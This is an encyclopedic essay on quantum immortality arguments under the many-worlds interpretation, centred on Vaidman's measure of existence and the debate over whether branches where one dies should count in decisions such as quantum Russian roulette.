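# Vaidman's measure of existence and quantum immortality arguments

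## Many worlds and the argument that one always survives

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a person should always expect to find themselves alive. Many-worlds is the view that every outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own parallel world, or branch. A person who faces a deadly risk therefore survives in some branches and dies in others, and some physicists and philosophers have concluded that this person should consider only the branches with survivors when deciding what to expect. The physicist Lev Vaidman disagrees, assigning each branch a quantity called its measure of existence and holding that people should care about their future branches in proportion to it. On this view, dying in most branches is about as bad as a high chance of dying in a single world.

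### Measurement without collapse

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state. Where a measurement has two possible outcomes, A and B, the state beforehand is usually a superposition: a sum of an A part and a B part, each multiplied by a complex number, its amplitude. Take a particle in the state

√(1/3) |A⟩ + √(2/3) |B⟩

where the brackets are simply labels for states. The amplitudes are about 0.58 and 0.82. The Born rule, which bears the name of the physicist Max Born, gives the probability of an outcome as the squared magnitude of its amplitude, so A has probability 1/3 and B has probability 2/3. Experimenters who repeat the measurement on many such particles do get A about a third of the time.

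Textbook quantum mechanics adds that the measurement collapses the state: one part remains, at random, and the other disappears. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed to do without the collapse. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, reduced Everett's theory to a single postulate, that every isolated system evolves according to the Schrödinger equation, the basic law for how quantum states change. The rest follows in a few steps. If the particle is definitely in state A, an observer who measures it ends up having seen A, and likewise for B. The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that each part of a sum evolves just as it would alone. The particle above therefore leads to

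√(1/3) |A⟩|observer sees A⟩ + √(2/3) |B⟩|observer sees B⟩

Both parts still exist. Each contains an observer who remembers setting up the experiment and getting one definite result, and contact with the surroundings very quickly stops the parts from noticeably affecting each other (physicists call this decoherence). These parts are the branches, which Vaidman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026), calls worlds. The earlier observer corresponds to both later observers, who are successors of the earlier one, and Vaidman considers it meaningless to ask which of them the earlier observer will be.

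It is now hard to see what the Born rule could describe. The quantum state at one time fixes the state at all later times, so an observer who knows the state knows everything relevant, including that both A and B will occur. Vaidman points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it makes no sense for this observer to ask for the probability of getting A instead of B. Counting branches does not help either, because two branches would give each outcome a probability of one half.

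Repetition makes the difficulty plainer. After 300 such measurements there is a branch for every possible sequence of results. Most of these sequences, by count, contain about 150 A's. If one weights each sequence by its squared amplitude, however, nearly all of the weight lies with sequences that contain about 100 A's, and that is what laboratories find. Tegmark worked through the case of equal amplitudes, in which counting and weighting agree. With unequal amplitudes they come apart, and a believer in many-worlds has to explain why squared amplitudes should guide anyone's expectations at all. (Vaidman's measure of existence is this same squared magnitude.)

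### Quantum Russian roulette

In most situations believers in many-worlds can use the Born rule and leave its justification for later. Quantum Russian roulette, also called quantum suicide, is a thought experiment in which they cannot. A quantum measurement decides whether a person lives or dies, and death, if it comes, comes too fast for the person to notice. Suppose that the person lives if the outcome is A and dies if it is B. If measurements collapse the state, the person survives one round with probability 1/3, and ten rounds in a row with probability 1 in 59,049. If many-worlds is true, the state after one round is

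√(1/3) |A⟩|alive⟩ + √(2/3) |B⟩|dead⟩

and after ten rounds there is still a branch in which the person is alive, although its squared amplitude is only 1/59,049.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent philosophy paper, uses "immortalists" for those who think the person should expect to survive and "mortalists" for believers in many-worlds who do not. Immortalists argue as follows.

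1. Every outcome with a non-zero amplitude occurs, so after the measurement there is a branch in which the person is alive.
2. No one experiences being dead. If death comes before awareness, the other branch holds nothing for the person to observe.
3. What a person should expect, looking ahead, is what some successor of theirs will experience.
4. Every successor who experiences anything is alive.
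5. The person should therefore expect to survive, with certainty, whatever the amplitudes are.

Writers have stated the argument in different ways. Tegmark reasoned that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the event, so many-worlds predicts that this observer survives. The philosopher David Lewis held in a 2004 paper that the experience of being dead "should never be expected to any degree at all". The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes this remark and then questions it. David Papineau, a philosopher who rejects the argument, stated its conclusion as the claim that the person's only successor is certain to emerge unharmed. Immortalists can also grant that much has been lost from the other branches. Finney (1998), in an early mailing-list debate, argued that a person with 100 identical copies who loses 50 of them is still alive, because there was only ever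 one consciousness, running in 100 brains at once.

Anyone who accepts many-worlds and does not believe in an afterlife can easily accept the first two premises, but not necessarily the third, which mortalists deny. In *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses Everett's Multiverse*, Sagona-Stophel (2023) stated the immortalist conclusion as an explicit "no death rule". Under this rule, the outcome "alive" has probability 1 and the outcome "dead" has probability 0 from the observer's own perspective, and the Born rule covers everything else. Sagona-Stophel rightly treated this as an addition to quantum mechanics, since the Schrödinger equation contains nothing about what anyone should expect. But the equation does not contain the Born rule either, and mortalists also have to add something to get from branches to expectations.

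An onlooker is in an ordinary position, with successors in both branches, and should expect, by the Born rule, to see the person die with probability 2/3. Ćirković (2004), in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?*, compared the two points of view using even odds and the Principal Principle, a rule from Lewis's earlier work that people should match their degree of belief in an outcome to its known objective chance. The lucky result has a chance of one half, yet the person inside seems entitled to be certain of it. Ćirković resolved the conflict by distinguishing two propositions: that the person survives in at least one branch, which has a chance of 1, and that the lucky result occurs in this particular branch, which has a chance of one half and is the one that concerns the onlooker. This saves the principle but does not establish the third premise, because survival in at least one branch may be certain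 and still not be what a person about to take the risk ought to care about.

### Origins of the argument

According to Ćirković, the physicist Euan Squires seems to have been the first to write about the thought experiment, in a 1986 book. A science fiction story by John Gribbin came out about a year earlier. Ćirković also lists Hans Moravec, Dieter Zeh and Huw Price among those who reached the idea independently. Squires assumed that there is no life after death and concluded that the player can observe only survival, which makes its subjective probability 1. The idea received little attention until Tegmark posted his 1997 paper, which a journal published the following year. Tegmark later stopped expecting survival to be certain.

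Everett never published the argument, but Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, wrote that Everett believed in quantum immortality, possibly as early as 1957. Mallah cited a biographical study by Eugene Shikhovtsev, apparently the work that the American Institute of Physics catalogues as Shikhovtsev and Ford's *Biographical sketch of Hugh Everett III* (2003). This report of a private belief came some two decades after Everett's death in 1982. Peter Byrne, another of Everett's biographers, thought it unlikely that Everett held the view.

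### From one sudden event to every danger

Immortalists extend the argument from surviving a single quantum measurement to living forever by arguing that every cause of death resembles the roulette. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, illustrated Lewis's version of this step with a pedestrian in the path of a truck. The human retina can respond to single photons, and in some branch one extra photon causes the pedestrian to notice the truck in time. Even after that chance has passed, the random motion of air molecules could in principle push the pedestrian sideways. Bruce put the odds against that at perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, but the amplitude is not zero, so by the first premise the branch exists.

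Turchin (2018) defended the idea in *Forever and Again* and stated the general claim formally in terms of observer-moments, the shortest periods of experience. Immortality means that for every observer-moment of a person at time t, there is at least one observer-moment of the same person at time t+1. No moment is the last, so there is no death from the person's own point of view. Turchin acknowledged that most objections concern the hidden assumption that the existence of a next moment somewhere is enough to count as surviving.

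Tegmark did not think that the argument stretched this far. Bruce reprinted a note from Tegmark's website that set three conditions for the thought experiment to work:

- **The trigger must be quantum.** A deterministic device, however unpredictable, gives the same result in every branch and does not put the person into a superposition of dead and alive.
- **Death or unconsciousness must come before awareness.** Otherwise there is a successor who knows the outcome and is about to die, and that successor's experience counts like any other.
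- **Death must be virtually certain where the outcome is unlucky.** Otherwise some of the successors are injured survivors.

Bruce doubted the first condition because chaotic processes quickly amplify tiny quantum differences, so the tumbling balls of a lottery machine, for example, fall differently in different branches. If he is right, the first condition excludes very little, but the other two exclude most accidents and illnesses, as Tegmark observed in his note.

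The argument fails for ordinary ageing for a related reason. According to Bruce, Tegmark took comfort from the fact that consciousness fades continuously. A person cannot experience a branch from which they are wholly absent, but they can experience one in which their thought is slower and their memory poorer, then one in which both are worse. The philosopher David Wallace made a similar point about space, arguing that consciousness belongs to large groups of neurons and that half a brain may carry on for a moment after the other half has gone.

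The physicist Chad Orzel (2011), in *You Will Never Die*, found this unconvincing because gradual biological decline results from countless small quantum events, so there should be a branch in which, by remarkable luck, Tegmark's mind never fades. Such a branch would exist, but the second premise removes only branches that contain no experience at all. The branches in which the mind is fading contain some experience, and they have nearly all of the weight. An immortalist who reasons consistently should therefore expect to fade, at least until the very last step, and what would survive that step is hardly a person any more.

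Lewis drew a darker conclusion in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001, published posthumously in 2004. He warned that believers in many-worlds should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". Bruce quotes the lecture's closing words and adds that Lewis compared this fate to that of the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who grow old and infirm but cannot die.

A simple calculation shows why the immortalist should expect injury. Suppose an accident kills a person in branches with a total weight of 0.99, maims them in branches with a weight of 0.0099, and leaves them unhurt in the remaining 0.0001. The immortalist drops the first figure and renormalises the other two, rescaling them to add up to one. The person should then expect to be maimed with probability 0.99, and each later accident starts from that worse position. Turchin, who defends quantum immortality,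 therefore calls it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because it implies that the likely result is serious injury and continued suffering.

David Deutsch, another physicist who accepts many-worlds, was less worried. According to Bruce, Deutsch answered at a seminar that in the vast majority of branches where people live extremely long lives, they are reasonably healthy and owe their long lives to advances in medicine. This is plausible for someone who is well today and looks centuries ahead, but Bruce was not entirely reassured, because it offers little to someone who has just been hit by a truck.

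### Expecting survival and learning from it

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separates two claims that are both called quantum immortality. The prospective claim is that a person who is going to face quantum Russian roulette should expect to survive it. The retrospective claim is that a person who has already survived can take this as confirmation that many-worlds is true.

In Tegmark's 1997 version of the quantum suicide experiment, a person has an even chance of surviving each round. A collapse theory therefore gives ten survivals in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024, while many-worlds, on the immortalist reading, gives them a probability of 1. Someone who survived ten rounds could reject collapse theories with a confidence of about 99.9%, and surviving more rounds would raise that figure. Tegmark remarked that the experimenter might become convinced of many-worlds but could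 never convince anyone else. An onlooker should give ten survivals a probability of 1 in 1,024 whichever theory is true, and in almost all branches the onlooker sees the person die.

According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Wallace and the physicist Sean Carroll mainly dispute the prospective claim, while Papineau also denies the retrospective one. Mallah rejects quantum immortality outright but accepted a limited form of the retrospective claim, allowing that a long run of survivals could be evidence for many-worlds if the observer were the only one ever to exist. Even that observer would have no reason to go through another round, because it would again halve the total weight of the branches in which they are alive.

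## Vaidman's measure of existence and his answer to quantum roulette

Vaidman, in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, a paper posted in 1996 and published in 1998, wrote the state of the universe as a sum of branches,

|Ψ⟩ = α₁|branch 1⟩ + α₂|branch 2⟩ + …

and defined the measure of existence of branch i as μᵢ = |αᵢ|². The measures of all the branches add up to 1. If a branch with measure μ splits into several, then the probability of finding oneself in the new branch with measure μᵢ is μᵢ/μ.

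Because of the division by μ, an observer's past luck doesn't affect the probabilities of later outcomes. Suppose an observer in a branch with a measure of one millionth measures the particle from the previous section, which has squared amplitudes of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The new branches have measures of one third and two thirds of a millionth, and dividing these by one millionth still gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

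### What the measure does

A branch with a small measure is no less real than one with a large measure. Vaidman wrote that there is in some sense "more" of one branch than of another. People have no reason to believe that their own branch has the largest measure, but it is still "as real as it can be". People also cannot feel their measure. A neutron with a tiny measure has the same mass and spin as one with measure 1, and moves in the same way. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vaidman applies this to people, defining a person's measure as the sum of the measures of all the branches that contain them. However small that measure is, things look just as bright and feel just as heavy to them.

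A person's present measure should affect a decision in one situation. Vaidman imagined a "superman" who lands on Earth with technology that can make whole branches interfere, as physicists already do with the paths of single neutrons. The superman offers Vaidman an even bet on a neutron that is about to meet a beam splitter. The splitter sends 10% of the neutron's wave (by squared amplitude) to one detector and 90% to another. The superman bets on the first detector and promises not to touch the neutron. Normally Vaidman should accept, because the second detector is nine times as likely to detect the neutron.

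But suppose Vaidman has done a quantum experiment since the superman arrived and got a very improbable result. Another branch, with a much larger measure, then contains a twin who got a more probable result. The superman can make this twin identical to Vaidman, memories included, and send the twin's neutron into the beam splitter from the other side. The two waves cancel at the second detector, and Vaidman loses. Only 10% of a wave entering from that side reaches the second detector, so the waves cancel completely only if the twin has three times Vaidman's amplitude, and therefore nine times his measure. If Vaidman has most of the measure, the superman cannot change the odds much and the bet is a good one.

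No one has technology remotely like this. Vaidman (2025), in *The many-worlds view of quantum mechanics*, still gave the measure two roles. It describes a branch's power to interfere with other branches, and it provides the probability of being in that branch. Only the probability role matters for quantum Russian roulette.

### The sleeping-pill experiment

The observer knows beforehand that both outcomes will occur, so it is not obvious what such a probability could be. Vaidman's solution is to ask the question after the measurement. An experimenter sets up a measurement with possible outcomes A and B, then takes a sleeping pill. If the outcome is A, assistants carry the sleeper to room A, and if it is B, to room B. The rooms look identical inside. There are now two successors, one in each room. Each wakes up and keeps their eyes closed, and someone asks them, "In which room are you?"

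This question has a definite answer, which the successors could learn by opening their eyes. Until then they do not know it, even if they know the complete quantum state of the universe, because that state includes a person in each room and neither can work out from it which one they are. An outsider cannot be ignorant in this way, because an outsider can only identify the successors by their rooms, and the probability that the person in room A is in room A is 1.

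McQueen and Vaidman (2018; journal publication 2019) explained in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability* that moving the sleeper is essential. They considered a professor whose student measures a particle and writes the result in a notebook.

- **The student leaves the closed notebook in the same position whatever the result.** The professor's body and brain may then be in the same state in both branches. There is only one professor, who is in both branches and cannot meaningfully ask which one they are in.
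- **The student turns the notebook to a different angle for each result.** Now there are two professors, and neither knows the result. But this is ordinary ignorance, because a professor who knew the quantum state could work out the result from the angle.
- **The student gently rotates the whole building after one of the results.** There are two professors who cannot tell their situations apart, and even complete knowledge of the quantum state would not help them.

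McQueen and Vaidman call the last case "clean" self-location uncertainty and admit that it is rare. Most experimenters look at their results without being put to sleep first, which might seem a serious weakness in the argument. In *Ontology of the Wave Function and the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, Vaidman accepted the philosopher Paul Tappenden's suggestion that being able to imagine the procedure is enough.

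### The Probability Postulate

The experiment gives the question a meaning but does not determine the probability, so Vaidman adds the Probability Postulate. Under this postulate, an observer should set their subjective probability of an outcome in proportion to the total measure of the branches with that outcome. Both successors have the same information, so both give room A a probability of 1/3. Vaidman treats this shared answer as the probability of A for the experimenter who went to sleep.

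Vaidman (2022), in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation?*, was clear that this value has to be postulated. The Schrödinger equation does not exclude branch counting, which Vaidman rejects because of the laboratory results. He does, however, offer arguments for the postulate. The one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that subjective probability depends on the measure in some way, and then shows that it must be proportional to it:

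1. If all branches have equal measures, the probability of an outcome is the proportion of branches that have it.
2. In the example, the A branch has measure 1/3 and the B branch has measure 2/3. The successor in the B branch makes a further measurement, with two equally weighted results that no one cares about.
3. There are now three branches with measure 1/3, one with A and two with B.
4. By the first step, A has probability 1/3 and B has probability 2/3.
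5. The further measurement was irrelevant and the measures simply add, so these were the right probabilities all along.

Someone who counts branches would accept the first step but reject the last, because on their view splitting the B branch makes B more likely. The argument therefore assumes that irrelevant splitting does not matter, which is plausible but is not part of the equation.

McQueen and Vaidman tried to support this assumption with symmetry and locality. In their thought experiment, a particle is in an equal superposition of three distant places, and an observer sleeps at each of them. An assistant moves any observer whose detector finds the particle to another room. Exactly one observer is moved in each branch, and the three situations are alike, so each observer should give a probability of 1/3 to having been moved. If someone far from the first observer then combines the other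 two parts of the particle's wave and sends them to a single detector, only two outcomes remain. Someone who counts branches equally would raise the first observer's probability to 1/2. But nothing has changed near the first observer, so if what happens in a place depends only on the quantum state there, the probability must still be 1/3.

McQueen and Vaidman compared branch counting to giving every US state the same probability after being dropped blindfolded at a random point in the country. The comparison doesn't quite support their case, because "a random point" already implies weighting states by area, and they still need to show that branches should be weighted by measure in the same way. The locality argument is better, although it too needs a premise about probability as well as one about physics.

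### From probability to care

The experimenter has to make decisions before going to sleep, when they are not uncertain about anything relevant. The Behavior Principle applies to these decisions, and it holds that people care about their successive branches in proportion to the branches' measures of existence.

Vaidman argued for this principle by considering bets. Suppose a ticket pays $30 if the outcome is A and nothing if it is B. The successors, with their eyes still closed, both consider the ticket worth $10. They will receive any winnings and bear the cost, so an experimenter who cares about them should buy the ticket for less than $10 and refuse to pay more. A believer in collapse would do the same, but because A has a one-in-three chance of happening.

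Unlike the Probability Postulate, the Behavior Principle is therefore not a separate postulate. But it depends on the Probability Postulate, because the successors agree on $10 only if they already weight their branches by measure. It also requires the experimenter to adopt the successors' wishes, which is easy to accept for a bet.

### Does the uncertainty come too late?

The philosopher David Albert objected that this uncertainty "comes too late in the game". People choose before a measurement, and in Vaidman's account they become uncertain only after it. Peter Lewis, another philosopher of physics, similarly objected that uncertainty about what has already happened comes at the wrong time to guide a decision.

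McQueen and Vaidman replied that Albert was looking for an earlier uncertainty that their account does not need. Before the measurement, the numbers represent how much the experimenter cares about each successor, which is enough to determine how the experimenter will bet. They also answered David Wallace, who had objected that in most experiments there is too little time between the measurement and the observation for anyone to be uncertain. They pointed out that someone who reads the set-up of a published experiment is usually uncertain about its result until they reach the results section.

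The reply to Albert works, but *Probability, Self-Location, and Quantum Branching* argues that probabilities of this kind typically violate reflection, the principle that people's present degrees of belief should match those they expect to have later. The experimenter is certain that both outcomes will occur and knows that every successor will wake up giving A a probability of 1/3. To connect the two, the experimenter has to care about successors in proportion to their measures, but a person who cared equally about all of them would not be making a mistake about physics.

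Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) raised a more general doubt. Someone who wakes up without an alarm and wonders what time it is is uncertain in the ordinary way, because biological processes determined when they woke and evidence about those processes is relevant. In pure self-location uncertainty, by contrast, no further process places "me" in one of the copies once there are two, so a credence has nothing to track. Adlam concluded that no consistent assignment of such credences is rationally compelling, and that in betting they merely express the bettor's goals. For example, a person who wants as many copies as possible to win will bet differently from one who wants the winnings to follow the measure. Adlam lists many-worlds among the theories that use these credences.

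*Probability of Self-Location in the Framework of the Many-Worlds Interpretation* (Vaidman 2025) mainly argues against a later version of Albert's objection. Captain Kirk steps into a faulty transporter, which produces two Kirks with their eyes closed, one in a blue outfit and one in a green one. In the quantum version, the result of a measurement determines the colour. Albert found it outrageous that science should depend on each Kirk's probability of being the one in blue or the one in green, because a theory of such probabilities could only be well confirmed "for *me*".

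Vaidman answered that if only the outfit differs, there is a single Kirk, wearing an outfit in a superposition of blue and green, and no question of who he is. For that question to arise, the transporter must send Kirk to two different places. Vaidman thinks a "self" should be something local in space and time that differs macroscopically from every other self, if only in its position. He thinks this definition makes the concept usable, and he blames abstract definitions of the self for most of the difficulties, including those that Adlam and others have raised. He also denied that people should be indifferent between successors who feel exactly alike. Local operations can make the successors and their surroundings identical in everything except amplitude, but the difference in amplitude is still a possible reason to favour one over another.

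Vaidman conceded to Albert that self-location probability is intrinsically subjective and that adding it to physics is a radical step. But he thinks the alternatives are worse, because they bring in randomness and action at a distance. This is a reason to accept the Probability Postulate together with many-worlds, but it will not persuade someone who, like Adlam, asks why a rational person must follow the postulate. Adlam's argument does little to help immortalists, though, because if people are free to weight their successors as they like, it is hard to see why they must ignore every branch in which they have none.

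Gao (2025), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Ground the Born Rule?*, argued that Vaidman's account may be inconsistent, because the branching that creates several copies also gives each a definite location. Vaidman has always accepted that each copy has a definite location, and holds that the copies are ignorant only of which location is theirs.

### Why not play for money?

Peter Lewis described the practical problem in a 2000 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Suppose someone offers a large prize for surviving quantum Russian roulette. A sensible person would refuse the classical game, but it seems that a believer in many-worlds should play the quantum one as often as possible, because one branch will end with a very rich and presumably happy survivor, and no one will be left in the other branches to regret the decision.

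Vaidman argues that by the Behavior Principle he should refuse, because the branches in which he is dead have a much larger total measure than the branch in which he is alive and rich. After Tegmark's ten rounds at even odds, the surviving branch has 1/1,024 of the original measure. We can assign death a value of 0, an ordinary life 1 and a rich life 2.

| | Refuse | Play ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
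| Share of the measure in which the person is alive | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Value, weighting all branches by measure | 1 | 2 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.002 |
| Value, counting survivors alone | 1 | 2 |

When outcomes are weighted by measure, playing is about 500 times worse than refusing, and the game is worth playing only if the prize makes life more than 1,024 times as valuable. A believer in collapse would get the same figures from a 1-in-1,024 chance of survival. For someone who counts only survivors, any prize is enough, regardless of the number of rounds.

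The two sides disagree only about which measure to divide by. Vaidman's 1998 rule divides the measure of a new branch by the measure of the branch that split, which gives the survivor 1/1,024. Immortalists renormalise, dividing by the total measure of the branches with survivors, which gives 1.

The sleeping-pill experiment does not settle which of them is right. In that experiment, every successor wakes up and can want the experimenter to have bet in a certain way. After ten rounds of roulette, the only successor knows they survived, and the other branches contain no one whose wishes the player could have considered. Laboratory statistics do not help either, since a person can collect them only while alive. Vaidman extends the Behavior Principle from branches that contain successors to branches that do not. This extension is natural and matches how people treat the risk of death in a single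 world, but the argument from bets does not establish it.

### A forced choice between two kinds of roulette

Vaidman allows that belief in many-worlds could sometimes change what a person does. Suppose someone forces him to play one round of Russian roulette but lets him choose between a classical and a quantum version. If he most wants at least one Lev Vaidman to exist afterwards, he should choose the quantum version. If he is terribly afraid of dying, he should choose the classical one, which offers a chance that no death occurs.

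With even odds, the quantum version is certain to leave him alive in half of the measure and dead in the other half. In the classical version, the result is the same in every branch but unknown to him, so he is equally likely to survive in all of them or in none. With the values used above, for an ordinary life and no prize, both versions are worth 0.5. The Behavior Principle favours neither, so he can follow his preference without violating it. Wanting at least one survivor is a reasonable way to break this tie, but a poor reason to start playing when he could refuse.

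Bruce's point about lottery machines suggests that a classical version may be hard to find, and the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips claimed in 2014 that even an ordinary coin toss splits the world. Vaidman considers how often the world splits outside the laboratory a complex question for physics. He doubts that every situation produces many branches of substantial measure, because people could not then predict even the near future.

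## Whether only the branches with survivors should count

In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), Papineau traced the disagreement between immortalists and mortalists to two rules for making choices. Under the first, people weigh only the outcomes that some successor of theirs will experience, and under the second they weigh all outcomes, including those where they have no successor.

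### Renormalising too early

Papineau was answering Peter Lewis, who had imagined an invitation to spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat. A radioactive atom has an even chance of decaying during the hour, which would release poison. Anyone who refuses risks an unpleasant but nonlethal punishment. Lewis reasoned that the usual quantum probabilities apply when a person has a successor for every outcome, but that when some outcomes leave no successor, the probabilities of the others must be renormalised to add up to one. He concluded that the person should be certain of coming out unharmed, and so should get in.

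Papineau called this "premature renormalization". After the hour, the survivor is right to be certain of having survived, just as the winner of a coin toss is right to be certain of having won. But the person has to choose before the hour begins. Papineau held that the relevant probabilities are those in the person's own branch at that time, which give survival a probability of one half.

Mark William O'Brien replies in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) that many-worlds contains no objective probability of one half for the person to match. Every outcome occurs, there are only squared amplitudes, and the two sides disagree about how these should guide expectations. This is a fair reply to Papineau's wording, but it also creates a difficulty for immortalists. They use squared amplitudes to divide their expectations between injured and unhurt survivors, so they need a reason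 to stop using them when a branch has no survivor. Papineau (2004) made this complaint in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* against David Lewis, who had also left out the deadly branches. A derivation of the Born rule that clearly covered branches without successors would settle the matter.

Renormalisation would be correct if the branches without survivors did not exist. Papineau considered this possibility because some "many minds" versions of Everett's theory use conscious minds to pick out the branches. On such a version, a future without minds might not form a branch. Most believers in many-worlds instead rely on decoherence, a physical process that separates branches whether or not anyone is in them. On that account the branches without survivors do exist, which supports the mortalists.

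### Less life, the same certainty

Mallah thinks the immortalist argument confuses two quantities. One is the total amount of conscious life, which he also calls a measure and takes to be proportional to squared amplitude. The other is the "effective probability" of an outcome, which is the measure of the people who see it divided by the measure of everyone who sees any outcome. For the particle with squared amplitudes of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the two quantities are as follows.

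| | Nobody dies | The person dies if the outcome is B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the successor who sees A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Measure of the successor who sees B | 2/3 | none |
| Total measure of living successors | 1 | 1/3 |
| Probability of A among living successors | 1/3 | 1 |

The probabilities among the living add up to 1 in both columns because each is divided by the total. An immortalist is therefore right that every survivor sees A, but the person can still have lost two thirds of their measure.

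An immortalist can answer that measure shrinks with every split anyway. After ten harmless measurements at even odds, each successor has 1/1,024 of the original measure, the same as the survivor of ten rounds of roulette, and no one thinks the measurements are dangerous. But the measurements leave 1,024 successors, whose measures add up to the original, while the roulette leaves only one. Mallah likewise points out, in discussing ageing, that a person who splits many times in a safe environment has the same total measure at the end as at the beginning.

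The answer is partly right, because the roulette survivor is no worse off than any one of the 1,024. The only loss is of people who would otherwise have existed, and immortalists deny that a self-interested person should count it.

Paul Tappenden defended this denial in a 2004 reply to Papineau. In the passage that Mallah quotes, Tappenden wrote that when death is possible "personal expectational weights part company with branch measures". People must value outcomes in proportion to measure in ordinary cases, but Tappenden saw no reason to assume that they must in deadly ones.

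Mallah answered that this would make sense only if the total amount of a person's consciousness stayed constant. The consciousness in the surviving branch would then have to increase when the person died in another branch, although nothing physical passes between the branches. Mallah added that, under such a rule, if one Bob lived in the distant past and copies of him later evolved on a million distant planets, the million copies together would have only as much consciousness as the first Bob.

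This is a good argument against a physical claim that Tappenden may not have been making. Mallah admits that he is reconstructing what Tappenden must have thought, and people can renormalise their expectations without believing that anyone's consciousness increases. Mallah also accepts that no utility function, meaning no way of assigning value to outcomes, is simply correct. To find out what people value, he proposes asking whether they would rather relive the same moments or die. Those who would rather relive them want more conscious life, even when it adds no new experience. Mallah reports that the many advocates of quantum suicide he spoke to all turned out to want more measure, but this evidence comes from informal conversations with an opponent of their view. He also warned that people might act on the argument for quantum suicide, and that some had already considered doing so.

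### What the other branches are worth

Sean Carroll's main objection, as O'Brien reports it, is that successors are different people once they have split, so one successor's gain does not compensate another for a loss. If a person makes an even bet that costs a dollar in one branch and wins a million dollars in the other, the loser is still a dollar poorer. In the same way, the survival of some versions of a person does not compensate the versions who die.

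The bet is still an excellent one, and taking it accords with the Behavior Principle. People who make decisions before a split have to add up gains and losses across successors somehow, even if no successor can share in another's winnings. The comparison with roulette is also imperfect, because losing the dollar leaves behind someone who regrets it and instant death does not. Carroll's better argument is that many people dread sudden oblivion for its own sake, apart from the grief it would cause others, and that the branches containing it are as real as the rest. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being left to regret the outcome. But it gives people a reason to refuse roulette only if they have this dread and feel it about oblivion in some branches as well as in all of them.

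Papineau argued that it makes sense to care about things other than experiences. A person can want a secret garden to flourish after their death even if no one will ever enjoy it. If a future is valuable because it contains a person's experiences, then a future without them is worth less. Papineau added that someone who ignored all outcomes without experience should also be willing to play Russian roulette if there were only one world, which is absurd.

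O'Brien accepts the point about the garden and limits the immortalist rule to the value that people get from their own experience, so an immortalist who is worried about bereaved relatives can still refuse to play. But O'Brien rejects the comparison with a single world, because the loser there has no successor, whereas in many-worlds one always exists. On Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, what matters in survival is psychological continuity with some later person, and in quantum roulette that continuity is unbroken. This explains why many-worlds might make a difference, but it does not show that continuity with a successor who has 1/1,024 of the measure is worth as much as continuity with successors who have all of it.

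### Two questions about the future

O'Brien thinks the two sides are often answering different questions. One is "What should I expect to happen in the future?" and the other is "In which future(s) should I expect to find myself?" The Born rule gives the answer to the first, even when it is about the person's own death. O'Brien takes the second to mean what a person's successors should expect to experience, given that the person will have successors somewhere. Branches without successors are irrelevant to that question, so leaving them out does not alter the Born rule.

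O'Brien compares this to asking what sort of home one could provide for a child. A prospective parent asking this has no reason to consider their income in branches where they have no child. That is right, but suppose the parent is choosing between two jobs, one of which offers a splendid home but makes having a child almost impossible. The child would live well in the rare branches where it existed, but a parent who wanted a child would not take the job for that reason. A conditional question is a poor guide to a choice that affects how often the condition holds, as the choice to play quantum roulette does. The immortalist has to add that one successor anywhere is enough, which the mortalist rejects.

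### Whether the Deutsch–Wallace derivation covers death

David Deutsch in 1999, and later Wallace in more detail, tried to derive the Born rule from decision theory. They argued that anyone who can rank the possible outcomes of a measurement, and whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, must weight branches by their squared amplitudes. If the derivation covers death, immortalists are irrational. Wallace does not draw that conclusion. In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), he rejected the immortalist view but admitted that he had no decisive refutation of it.

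O'Brien argues that the derivation "begins too late". It turns a ranking of outcomes into a rule for choices, but the immortalist has already denied that oblivion belongs in a self-interested ranking. Wallace made a related general remark in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*. The principle that rational people maximise expected utility does not determine their utility function. For example, learning that many-worlds is true might lead someone who has driven home drunk without an accident to care much more about the branches where someone died.

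To reach their conclusion, immortalists have to remove the deadly branches from the sum, as O'Brien recognises, because changing the value of death is not enough. With the earlier values of 1 for an ordinary life and 2 for a rich one, and a surviving measure of 1/1,024, a person who weights all branches by measure does better by playing than by refusing only if death has a value above 0.999. More rounds push this figure even closer to 1. Someone who valued death so highly would hardly mind dying in every branch, but immortalists do mind that.

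Counting only the branches with survivors has an odd result. Death in every branch is a disaster, but death in all except a branch of measure 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is no loss to a self-interested person. An immortalist can reply that the first case never arises, because some branch always contains a survivor. Even so, most people who rank certain death below life would expect near-certain death to rank close to certain death.

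A delay before death also matters. One of Wallace's axioms requires a rational person's preferences to be consistent over time. Suppose death comes painlessly an hour after the split. During that hour, the person's successor in the unlucky branch would gladly accept an offer to cancel it. Being indifferent to this death beforehand therefore conflicts with what the person will want later. The philosopher Charles Sebens made a similar point about expectations. If there is any delay, several copies exist for a short time, each can wonder whether it is the one that will live, and none has to be maximally optimistic.

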